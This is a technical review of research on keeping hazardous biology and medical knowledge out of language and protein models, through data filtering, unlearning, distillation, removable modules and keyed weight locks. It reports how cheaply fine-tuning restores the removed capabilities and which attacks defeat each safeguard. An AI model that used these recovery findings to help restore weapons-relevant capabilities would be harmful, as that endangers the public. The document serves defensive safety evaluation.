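Before using the WMDP biology questions, which are the standard test, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the tested model never sees the options together, and they compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

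On that second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the full model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to unwanted text. The advantage of filtering appeared later, during fine-tuning.

The effect at Anthropic was smaller. Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured above chance. The full model got 33.7% of the weapons-related questions right and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the full model's 8.7 points above chance. That is a real difference, but the full model had little of this capability to begin with. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how durable the reduction is.

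In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts, O'Brien was pleased that two teams had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods, but he found that conclusion hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results from filtering.

The most striking number comes from Rathi and Radford, who report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest model, which has 1.8 billion weights. They measured how badly the filtered model predicts medical text, then estimated how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to do equally badly:

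slowdown = (computing used to pretrain the filtered model) / (computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error on medical text)

A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model is about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

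The 7,000-fold ratio describes how inefficiently a model learns medicine from text with the medicine taken out. It doesn't measure how much computing it takes to undo the filter, because someone who wants the capability back will train on medical text. The figure also presumably depends on extending a trend line past the last measurement. Rathi and Radford's models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and with their way of training, computing grows roughly with the square of size, so the largest used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing than the largest would be smaller than any of these.

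Other tests confirm that the filtered models had very little medical knowledge. They scored around chance on two medical exams, and in response to everyday health questions, one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

### What happens to neighbouring knowledge

Filtering out all of medicine, including harmless topics such as bone cysts, shows that the method works, but a developer worried about weapons wants to remove only a small part of biology and keep the rest.

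In published tests, filtering appears to do little harm to a model's other knowledge, partly because of which subjects the researchers tested. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions and found only minor effects. They left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the material the researchers had tried to remove. This is a reasonable way to keep the measurements separate, but virologists are the people most likely to notice what a biosecurity filter removed, and the test provides little evidence of how filtering affects them.

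Token filtering harms related knowledge less than document filtering does, but still harms it slightly. Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million weights, removing from 3% to 50% of the tokens. Among models that were equally weak at medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering. In their largest models, token filtering still lowered biology scores slightly but did not change scores in other sciences and the humanities.

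Chen and colleagues likewise found that scores in chemistry and biology fall first when the filter is too aggressive. They could choose a threshold that caused no significant loss on any harmless test, but that same threshold removed only a third of the above-chance score.

Filtering also works better for some capabilities than for others. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as the details of a laboratory technique, and fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. Skill at hacking probably lies in between, since it draws on ordinary programming, but none of these experiments tried to filter it out.

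### Fine-tuning a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the documents about weapons-related biology for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models remained more resistant than models treated with circuit breaking in every comparison except one, a multiple-choice test in which the researchers altered the models' activations directly.

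The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles on general subjects. The circuit-broken models' biology scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the articles had taught the models that much specialised biology, the filtered models would have learned it too, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge.

The resistance to 10,000 steps is harder to interpret. Casper, who led the work with O'Brien, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is much more careful, calling 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning and adding that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

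In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps takes close to 10 hours on a single H200, a high-end AI chip, and costs about $50. They treat this much training as enough to undo the filter, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the filter withstood. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a complete recovery would cost more than $50, but the filter's known resistance is still only to an attack that almost anyone could afford. Rosati and colleagues re-tested the same models in October 2026 and found that rewriting the weights in an equivalent form removed much of the filtered model's advantage in a short attack.

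O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the larger obstacle, because even the harmless WMDP material was costly to produce and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. This is plausible, although the documents in their own experiment were largely existing scientific papers, so someone repeating the attack would need to know which papers to collect but would not have to write them. They say that nobody knows how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well it works.

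Rathi and Radford measured recovery differently, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it could predict new ones as well as the full model could. At 1.8 billion weights, a model unlearned with RMU needed the least training. A model trained with medical documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and one trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The factor of 13 is the right figure for how much training recovery takes, and it is far lower than 7,000.

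### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

Filtering doesn't stop a model from inferring missing knowledge from the text that remains, so Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second measure. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens, from the training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the filtered data, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent tends to severely damage a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps repaired most of the damage.

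This works surprisingly well. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other objectives, most of which specified what the model should predict in place of the medical text, and none gave a better balance of resistance and general ability. O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing false biology into their training data, but it added little protection and often improved the models' scores on the real questions. It may be easier to make a model uncertain about a subject than to give it consistent wrong beliefs.

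Glarou and Jaggi used the same target as Rathi and Radford, the full model's error on new medical papers. The table shows results for their largest models, which have 1.03 billion weights. The middle columns give how much higher each model's prediction error on exam questions was than the full model's, before any fine-tuning.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed to recover | Compared with document filtering |
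|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

RMU reduced the model's ability in medicine the most but hardly affected how quickly the model recovered it. A developer who chose a method by testing the models before release would have picked RMU over DETER. RMU also reduced the model's ability in biology about twice as much as DETER did.

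DETER's advantage grew with model size. It needed about 3 times as many tokens as filtering alone at 113 million weights, and about 13.5 times as many at 521 million. Token filtering did less well here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments, where removing tokens was roughly 9 times as durable as removing documents. The models differed in size and in how much text the filters removed, so the discrepancy doesn't show that either team made a mistake, but it makes any single multiplier look unreliable.

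All these multipliers also apply to very small amounts of training. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, which makes roughly 20.6 billion tokens for the largest. The recovery cost of their best method is therefore

2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

of the pretraining tokens. Filtering alone lasted for 0.0005%. Every method they tested failed within their fine-tuning budget, and they say so plainly.

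### Why the estimates are so far apart

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on 305 million tokens of scientific papers. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model lost its resistance after 0.10 million, about one three-thousandth as many. The gap needs explaining because both teams filtered web text to remove documents on a life-science subject, and both used scientific papers for the later training.

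Most of it probably comes from the finish line, which is the full model's error on medical papers before any fine-tuning on them. The full model learned its medicine mainly from web pages, whereas the filtered model is fine-tuned on the same kind of text used to test it. Predicting medical papers depends partly on knowing medicine and partly on knowing how the papers are written, including their stock phrases, abbreviations and section headings. A model can learn these conventions quickly. A question about a particular biological fact is more demanding, since style doesn't help and the fine-tuning text may not contain the answer.

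Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. Their suppressed model caught up on medical papers after 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, but after about 16 million tokens its error on medical exam questions was still higher than that of the model weakened only by data filtering.

The full models also differed. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 80 tokens per weight, four times as many as Glarou and Jaggi, and it had nearly seven times as many weights. A larger, better-trained full model is harder to match because it has learned more. The subjects may also matter. Medicine is discussed all over the web, so removing the most medical documents still leaves a good deal about illness in the training data, whereas the biology relevant to weapons is a narrower subject and probably easier to remove thoroughly.

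The two studies measure different things, so their figures of 0.1 million and 305 million tokens are not the ends of a range that contains the true durability of filtering. Test questions are the more relevant measure for a developer worried about what someone could find out from a model. Text prediction works even for small models that would fail any exam, which is why researchers with limited computing power use it.

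### Protein models

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body whose staff had also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on a different kind of model, the protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn by filling in hidden letters in millions of these strings. Biologists use them to predict, for instance, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working.

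Many developers of specialist biological AI models release the weights, and few add safeguards. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 95% of leading general-purpose language models have some safeguard, compared with 1.4% of other biological AI models. Developers of specialist models who do take precautions often filter the training data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

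Maiwald and colleagues trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5% of the data. Filtering barely changed prediction error on non-viral proteins. On viral proteins, the filtered models did worse than models trained on all the data, and the gap was wider at larger sizes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, scores for predicting viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. For non-viral mutations, the scores rose by 0.232 and 0.231 respectively.

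This is about as clean a separation as any filtering study has achieved, partly because public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so nobody has to judge whether a document is dangerous. The effect varied across virus families, though. Retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral proteins, and for some other families the filter made hardly any difference to mutation predictions.

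Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld. At every size, this restored performance to the full model's level on viral letter-filling and, on average, on viral mutations. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion weights, cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

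That sounds like the opposite of *Deep Ignorance*, but the underlying costs are similar.

| Study | Weights | Subject withheld | What had to recover | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Accuracy on test questions | 305 million, withstood | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Error on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
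| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Error on medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Error on viral proteins | About 0.8–1.3 billion | About 0.25–0.4% |

(The last row's token counts are calculated from the compute that Maiwald and colleagues report.) Relative to pretraining, the protein filter took the most training to undo. One team called its result tamper-resistant by comparison with earlier defences, while the other called its result not durable given what people can afford. Affordability is the better standard when deciding whether to release weights.

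There is still reason to expect small specialist models to be easier to restore than large general ones, most obviously because the missing data is easier to get. Most of the viral sequences that a developer might withhold are already in public databases, labelled and in exactly the format the model takes as input. To restore a language model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, somebody has to find and select suitable text, which may take expertise. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting data out of their $79 figure, which they think is fair for proteins but perhaps not for other subjects.

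Larger models also took more computation to recover. The two smallest needed less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), the one with 650 million weights needed 4.1 to 4.6, and the largest needed 14 to 24. The larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but the filter had left them further behind. If the trend continued, the computation needed to undo the filter might become a real obstacle for much bigger models. But the trend may not hold for language models. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining effort to recover, and Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens than their smaller ones.

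A narrow model may also have less related knowledge to build on. Filtering out some virus families hardly affected the model's performance on others, which suggests that it learned each family mostly from that family's own sequences. Maiwald and colleagues see this as support for restricting access to the most sensitive data, since a model trained without that data could not easily work out what was missing.

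The independence was limited, since training the filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins improved its viral predictions enough to close 63% of the original gap with the full model. The full model improved more from the same training, so it stayed ahead. But someone who wanted only the full model's performance on release could have recovered most of the difference without training on any viral proteins.

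All of these scores measure how well a model handles viral proteins in general, and no accepted test connects them to the ability to cause harm. Restoring the scientific tool's accuracy cost $79, but we can infer little from that about how dangerous the tool would be.

### Giving the model the missing knowledge

Users can also give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt, without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. It was told to write questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt.

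Circuit breaking did better here, because it disrupts a model's handling of the subject even when the answer is in the prompt. Combining it with filtering protected against both ordinary fine-tuning and supplied text. No defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried held up when they fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract together.

The test is easy, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless whenever a search engine is available. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that, by design, anyone with the abstract could have answered the question without a model. A model adds more when it can combine many sources, identify what they leave out and help when something goes wrong in the laboratory. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do these things, and it might do them badly if it had to learn a whole field from its prompt.

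For a developer that keeps the weights private, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford propose making the full model by training the filtered one further on the removed material, so the developer wouldn't have to pretrain a second model from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an adversary. If the weights leaked, that difference would depend largely on whether the adversary had the removed data.

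## Weak variants made by distillation or by removable parts

Filtering has produced the weak models that are hardest to restore, but a developer who also wants a full model has to pay for more training. Several newer methods aim to produce both versions from a single investment in training. Some copy the wanted abilities of a finished model into fresh or partly scrambled weights. Others concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model.

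### Two models that answer alike

Unlearning can make a model answer as though it had never learned a subject. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this is enough to keep the model weak or whether it also needs to be copied into fresh weights.

They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, which was the ability they wanted to remove. As a never-taught baseline, they trained the same kind of model on the English alone. They then trained the full model to copy the baseline's predictions on text in both languages, measuring the mismatch with the KL divergence:

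KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the two models give to w as the next token, and the sum runs over every token in their vocabulary. The result is zero only if the predictions are identical. Training brought it close to zero, which is the most any unlearning method could be expected to achieve. A second student, started from random weights, learned to copy the baseline equally well.

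Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the baseline and both students on Korean, using several training speeds and judging each model by its fastest recovery. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights was about as slow as the baseline. A second experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, had the same result.

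Since the two students behaved alike, the difference must have been in their weights. The former full model's weights were presumably still close to values that would make it good at Korean, as unlearned models' weights tend to be. The fresh student's weights had never been close to such values, and its teacher's predictions contained no useful Korean to copy.

Real developers don't have a model that was never taught the unwanted skills, since they could simply release it if they did. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearned models as teachers and trained students with random starting weights to copy them. The students relearned the removed skills much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The students' resistance also depended on the quality of the teacher. On arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on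 the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to remove. A teacher unlearned with MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted material, had 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better.

This approach also needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The developer uses labelled examples to make the teacher unlearn the subject, but doesn't have to sort the rest of the data. The teacher's predictions on unlabelled Korean text are useless, so the student learns nothing useful from them.

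### Scrambling the weights part of the way

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues proposed a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Unlearn the subject in the full model with a standard method. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher, shrink all its weights and add random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

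The weights after the second step are

θ_noised = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is a set of random numbers like those that initialise a new model, β sets how strong the noise is, and α sets how much of the old weights it replaces. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the copy starts from scratch. Raising α made the model harder to restore but also more expensive to repair. The amount of noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding any noise could work too. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

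At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing. That figure counts training steps. In each step of distillation the teacher also processes the text, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the computing. If the figure leaves this out, the true range is about 80% to 107%, and most of the saving disappears. The saving in labels is more certain. A developer that already planned to distill its model into one that is smaller and cheaper to run would also need little extra computing to make the model unlearn the subject first.

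The evidence on dangerous subjects is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they trained the copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original pretraining. That is plausible, but UNDO clearly beat other methods only in the tests on Korean and multiplication in small models. The Gemma test also had no baseline, because nobody has a version of Gemma that was never taught the WMDP material.

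### Reserving a place for the subject

Distillation gives the developer two separate models. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead controls where a single model stores what it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version called selective gradient masking (SGTM).

The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, the subject was biology, and the reserved part was 64 of each layer's 4,096 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. Pretraining then treats text according to its label.

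| Text | What runs when the model makes a prediction | What the text may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole model | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as something else | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

After pretraining, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its weights to zero. The rest of the model keeps working because it was also trained without the reserved part. The 2024 version blocked the training signal at an earlier point in the calculation. This disturbed the rest of the model more and still let some of the unwanted text change it.

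SGTM's main advantage over filtering is how it handles unlabelled text. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from all of it. With SGTM, the reserved part of the model is already better at biology than the rest, so unlabelled biology text also mostly changes that part, an effect known as absorption. When the developer deletes the contents of the reserved part, most of what the model learned from that text is deleted too.

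Shilov and colleagues measured absorption using children's stories in English and Spanish, for which they knew the true labels. They left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, their model with 64 million weights was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage was higher for smaller models. The trend is promising, but the models ranged from only 8 million to 64 million weights, so it is weak evidence about commercial models.

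The biology test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The version without the reserved part needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350. A model whose training left out only the biology articles needed 325, and one treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 50.

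Those 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, two thirds as much as the whole training set, which had about 137 million. The 92 million tokens equal about 2.5% of pretraining, compared with 0.0005% for Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model. Much of the gap probably comes, again, from the level of performance each model had to reach. Here the full model had trained on the same kind of encyclopedia article as the test used, so its performance was much harder to match.

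The model without its reserved part was also slightly worse at everything else. A normally trained model could have matched its general knowledge with about 5% less compute (the paper also gives 6%). For medicine, chemistry and the environment, the figure was 38%, compared with 7% for filtering out biology alone and 67% for the stricter filter. This general weakness could explain part of the slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, so that they were as weak as the SGTM model on general knowledge, SGTM's result was in line with the weaker filter's.

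The bigger problem for a developer who wants to sell both versions is that the full version, the model before deletion, was poor at biology. A normally trained model could have matched its performance in biology with 85% less computing, because the reserved part was small and had to learn the subject almost alone. With looser settings that figure fell to 30%, and deletion still removed most of the biology. However, the fine-tuning results come from the strict settings, which leave the full version too poor at biology to sell to biologists.

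### Modules for different users

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), around the need for several versions. They add small modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject, next to a large core that is always on. The output of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

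where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

During training, a virology paper runs through the core and the virology module. It always changes the module, but it changes the core only some of the time, with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability improves the model's performance on ordinary text but makes the removed subjects easier to recover. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off in a model with 26 million weights that writes children's stories, using topics such as alien encounters as the "restricted subjects". They report results as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model would need to match the tested model's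 performance. As they raised the probability from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 for ordinary stories and from 0.78 to 0.97 for the removed topics after fine-tuning. At a probability of 1, fine-tuning therefore restored nearly all of the removed ability. They chose 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for the real subjects, so the core does learn something from restricted text.

Even so, it behaved much like a never-taught model:

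| Method (children's stories) | Ordinary stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

(The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering because a story about aliens is still mostly ordinary English.)

They then trained models with 800 million weights, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as restricted subjects. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, both before and after fine-tuning, with little loss of general ability. Fine-tuning again undid most of what MaxEnt had achieved. GRAM remained close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

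Larger versions of all these models also seemed more resistant, but the test favours large models. The fine-tuning data was always about half a million tokens per subject. That is 1.3% of the full model's training data on the subject at 800 million weights, and about 0.2% at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect that more data would restore some of the capability even in filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much fine-tuning data.

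A simpler alternative to GRAM is to pretrain the core on filtered data, freeze it, and train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each restricted subject. With complete labels, the adapters did about as well as GRAM at 800 million weights. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on at once, and much better when half of the labels were missing. In that case, before any fine-tuning, its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both adapters and filtering. A developer with one restricted subject and reliable labels may need only an adapter.

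Researchers have so far judged SGTM and GRAM only by how well models predict text. Roland and colleagues point out that nobody knows what happens to the separation during the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Moving knowledge that is already there

A developer with a finished model can't use SGTM or GRAM without starting again. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, described a way to move existing knowledge into a removable part. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. It has four steps:

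1. In every layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, relative to general text. Copy them and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts. The router learns to send each kind to the right place.
3. Remove the copies, then apply RMU to the remaining model to suppress whatever hazardous knowledge is left.
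4. Put the copies back, give the whole model its usual instruction training, and remove them again before release.

The models were Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, all released in 2026 and far larger than the others discussed so far in connection with removable parts. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Removing the copies lowered it only to 62.9%, and RMU lowered it the rest of the way. The copies did hold a lot of the knowledge, since putting them back into the cleaned model raised its score to 80.8%, but much of the same knowledge evidently remained in the original weights.

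The relevant test for someone who downloads the released model is the one in which Jin and colleagues removed the copies before fine-tuning, because a downloader has no copies to put back. The result they emphasise comes from the fourth step, in which the copies were present during fine-tuning to absorb what the model learned, and the developer then removed them. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored only 42.8%, while a version treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%.

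| Model (biosecurity) | Full model | Copies removed, RMU applied | After fine-tuning | Recovery fraction | Recovery fraction, RMU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 60% | 87% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 65% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 49% | 64% |

REX still does better than RMU here, but its models regained half to two thirds of the capability. The fine-tuning was mild, using general instructions from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life sciences. They had no baseline model that had never been taught this knowledge, but training on general articles had not raised the biology scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The knowledge that REX models regained without any biology in the fine-tuning data must therefore have been in their weights all along, and someone who used biology texts would presumably recover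 more.

On the cybersecurity questions, the recovery fraction was only 26% to 29%. The full models did much worse on these questions, scoring 51% to 59%, so there was less to recover.

How much general ability the models lost depended on which subject was removed. Removing biosecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 5.6 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of that exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU by no more than 2.4 points, but Gemma's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%. Instruction training restored most of the lost mathematics score.

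### A lock inside the released weights

Everyone who downloads a tiered language model gets the restricted capability, but only people with a secret key can use it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the arrangement of the weights as the lock. The key lists which attention heads and neurons to swap between layers. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

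Swapping parts of an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer must train the model to work in both arrangements from the start. During pretraining, the developer updates the swappable weights only in the keyed arrangement and all the other weights in both, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the weights that are never swapped. The developer then trains the swappable weights on the restricted material in the keyed arrangement, penalizing any change in the public arrangement's predictions.

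In a model with 650 million weights, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish while the public one did not improve. The keyed arrangement also learned to follow instructions, winning more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test, compared with about 15% for the public one. In a smaller model with 180 million weights, the keyed arrangement memorised 400 invented biographies, and the public one couldn't recall any of them.

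El Feghali and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has half of the biographies but no key. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on that half and tested it on the rest. Even after 100 passes through the data, it got none of them right, and neither did two models that had never been taught any biographies. Applying part of the key didn't help until more than 90% of the swaps were correct.

This is a much better result than for password-locked models, where a few good examples were often enough to restore the hidden ability. The test was easy to pass, though, because it used invented facts taught late in training, a kind of information that also resisted recovery in Deeb and Roger's experiments. El Feghali and colleagues did not try to recover the Spanish or the instruction following by fine-tuning, although testing a skill would have been more informative.

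The loss of general ability was small. The model with 180 million weights needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one.

### What the developer has to assume

UNDO, SGTM and REX all keep the dangerous part away from the recipient. GRAM does too if the developer deletes the modules before release. Switching the modules off is enough when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but anyone who downloads the model could switch them back on.

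A developer who withholds the part has to assume that little of the knowledge remains elsewhere in the model. This seems reasonable for SGTM and GRAM, at least in small models, and doubtful for REX. The developer also has to assume that recipients will find it hard to teach the model the subject again. As with a filtered model, that depends on the data and computing they have. Finally, the removed part must stay secret. If someone leaks a REX model's removed experts, anyone can put them back into any downloaded copy.

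A tiered language model has to meet all of these conditions, with the key in place of the removed part. It must also be impossible to work out the key from the weights for as long as anyone cares about the capability. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of this. A simple check of the weights' sizes gave a rough idea of which ones the key would move, though not where to, and they didn't test more determined searches. If somebody finds a faster method in five years, the developer can't change the key for copies already downloaded.

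In return, the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up only about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for an adapter. But 1.9 gigabytes is an ordinary download, so it is hard to see why a developer would take the extra risk with weapons biology. The lock makes more sense for something like licensed data, where a failure would only cost money.

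## Whether theory can guarantee that a capability stays removed

An experiment can show only that a weakened model withstands the fine-tuning that one team thought of. RMU, TAR and RepNoise all looked stronger before other teams tried to undo them. A mathematical proof could in principle cover attempts that nobody has made yet. It would have to show more than that the model's weights contain no information about a task, which is the most obvious basis for a proof. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a model with no such information can still learn the task in one training step.

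### What a guarantee would have to say

The rating of a safe states how long it resists which tools. A guarantee for a weakened model needs the same two parts, a minimum number of training steps and a family of attackers. Rosati and colleagues call such a guarantee a certificate:

B(γ) ≤ the smallest hitting time of any attacker in the family

The hitting time, or recovery time, is the number of training steps before the model's average error falls to a chosen threshold. γ is a quantity the developer can calculate at release, such as how much information about the subject remains, and B converts it into a minimum number of steps. If B(0) were 1,000 and no information remained, the developer could promise that no attacker in the family would restore the capability in fewer than 1,000 steps. The promise has to hold for every model with the same γ.

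*The Unseen Threat* (2026) explains that certified unlearning requires the unlearned model to be statistically almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. Fine-tuning is only a further calculation on the weights, so two models that are indistinguishable at release should also learn the removed material at about the same speed. That would rule out the head start that unlearned models have shown in relearning experiments. But it would not guarantee that the capability stays removed, because if the retrained model can learn the subject quickly, the certified one can too.

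These proofs are also hard to obtain for large models. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) shows that an unlearning method can do no better than retraining if its proof holds however the developer trained the original model.

### The same information at different speeds

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(Y; W) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | W) is the uncertainty that remains once W is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If a model's weights reveal the result, the mutual information between the weights and the result is one bit. If the weights are unrelated to the result, it is zero. Deeb and Roger proposed zero mutual information as the standard for real removal.

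The simplest example in the October paper is a model with a single weight, θ, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. The training data consist of one harmful example, whose correct answer Y is +1 or −1 depending on a coin toss, and some safe examples, whose correct answer is 0. The error is ½(θ − answer)², so with a step size of 0.5, each training step moves θ halfway to the correct answer for the current example.

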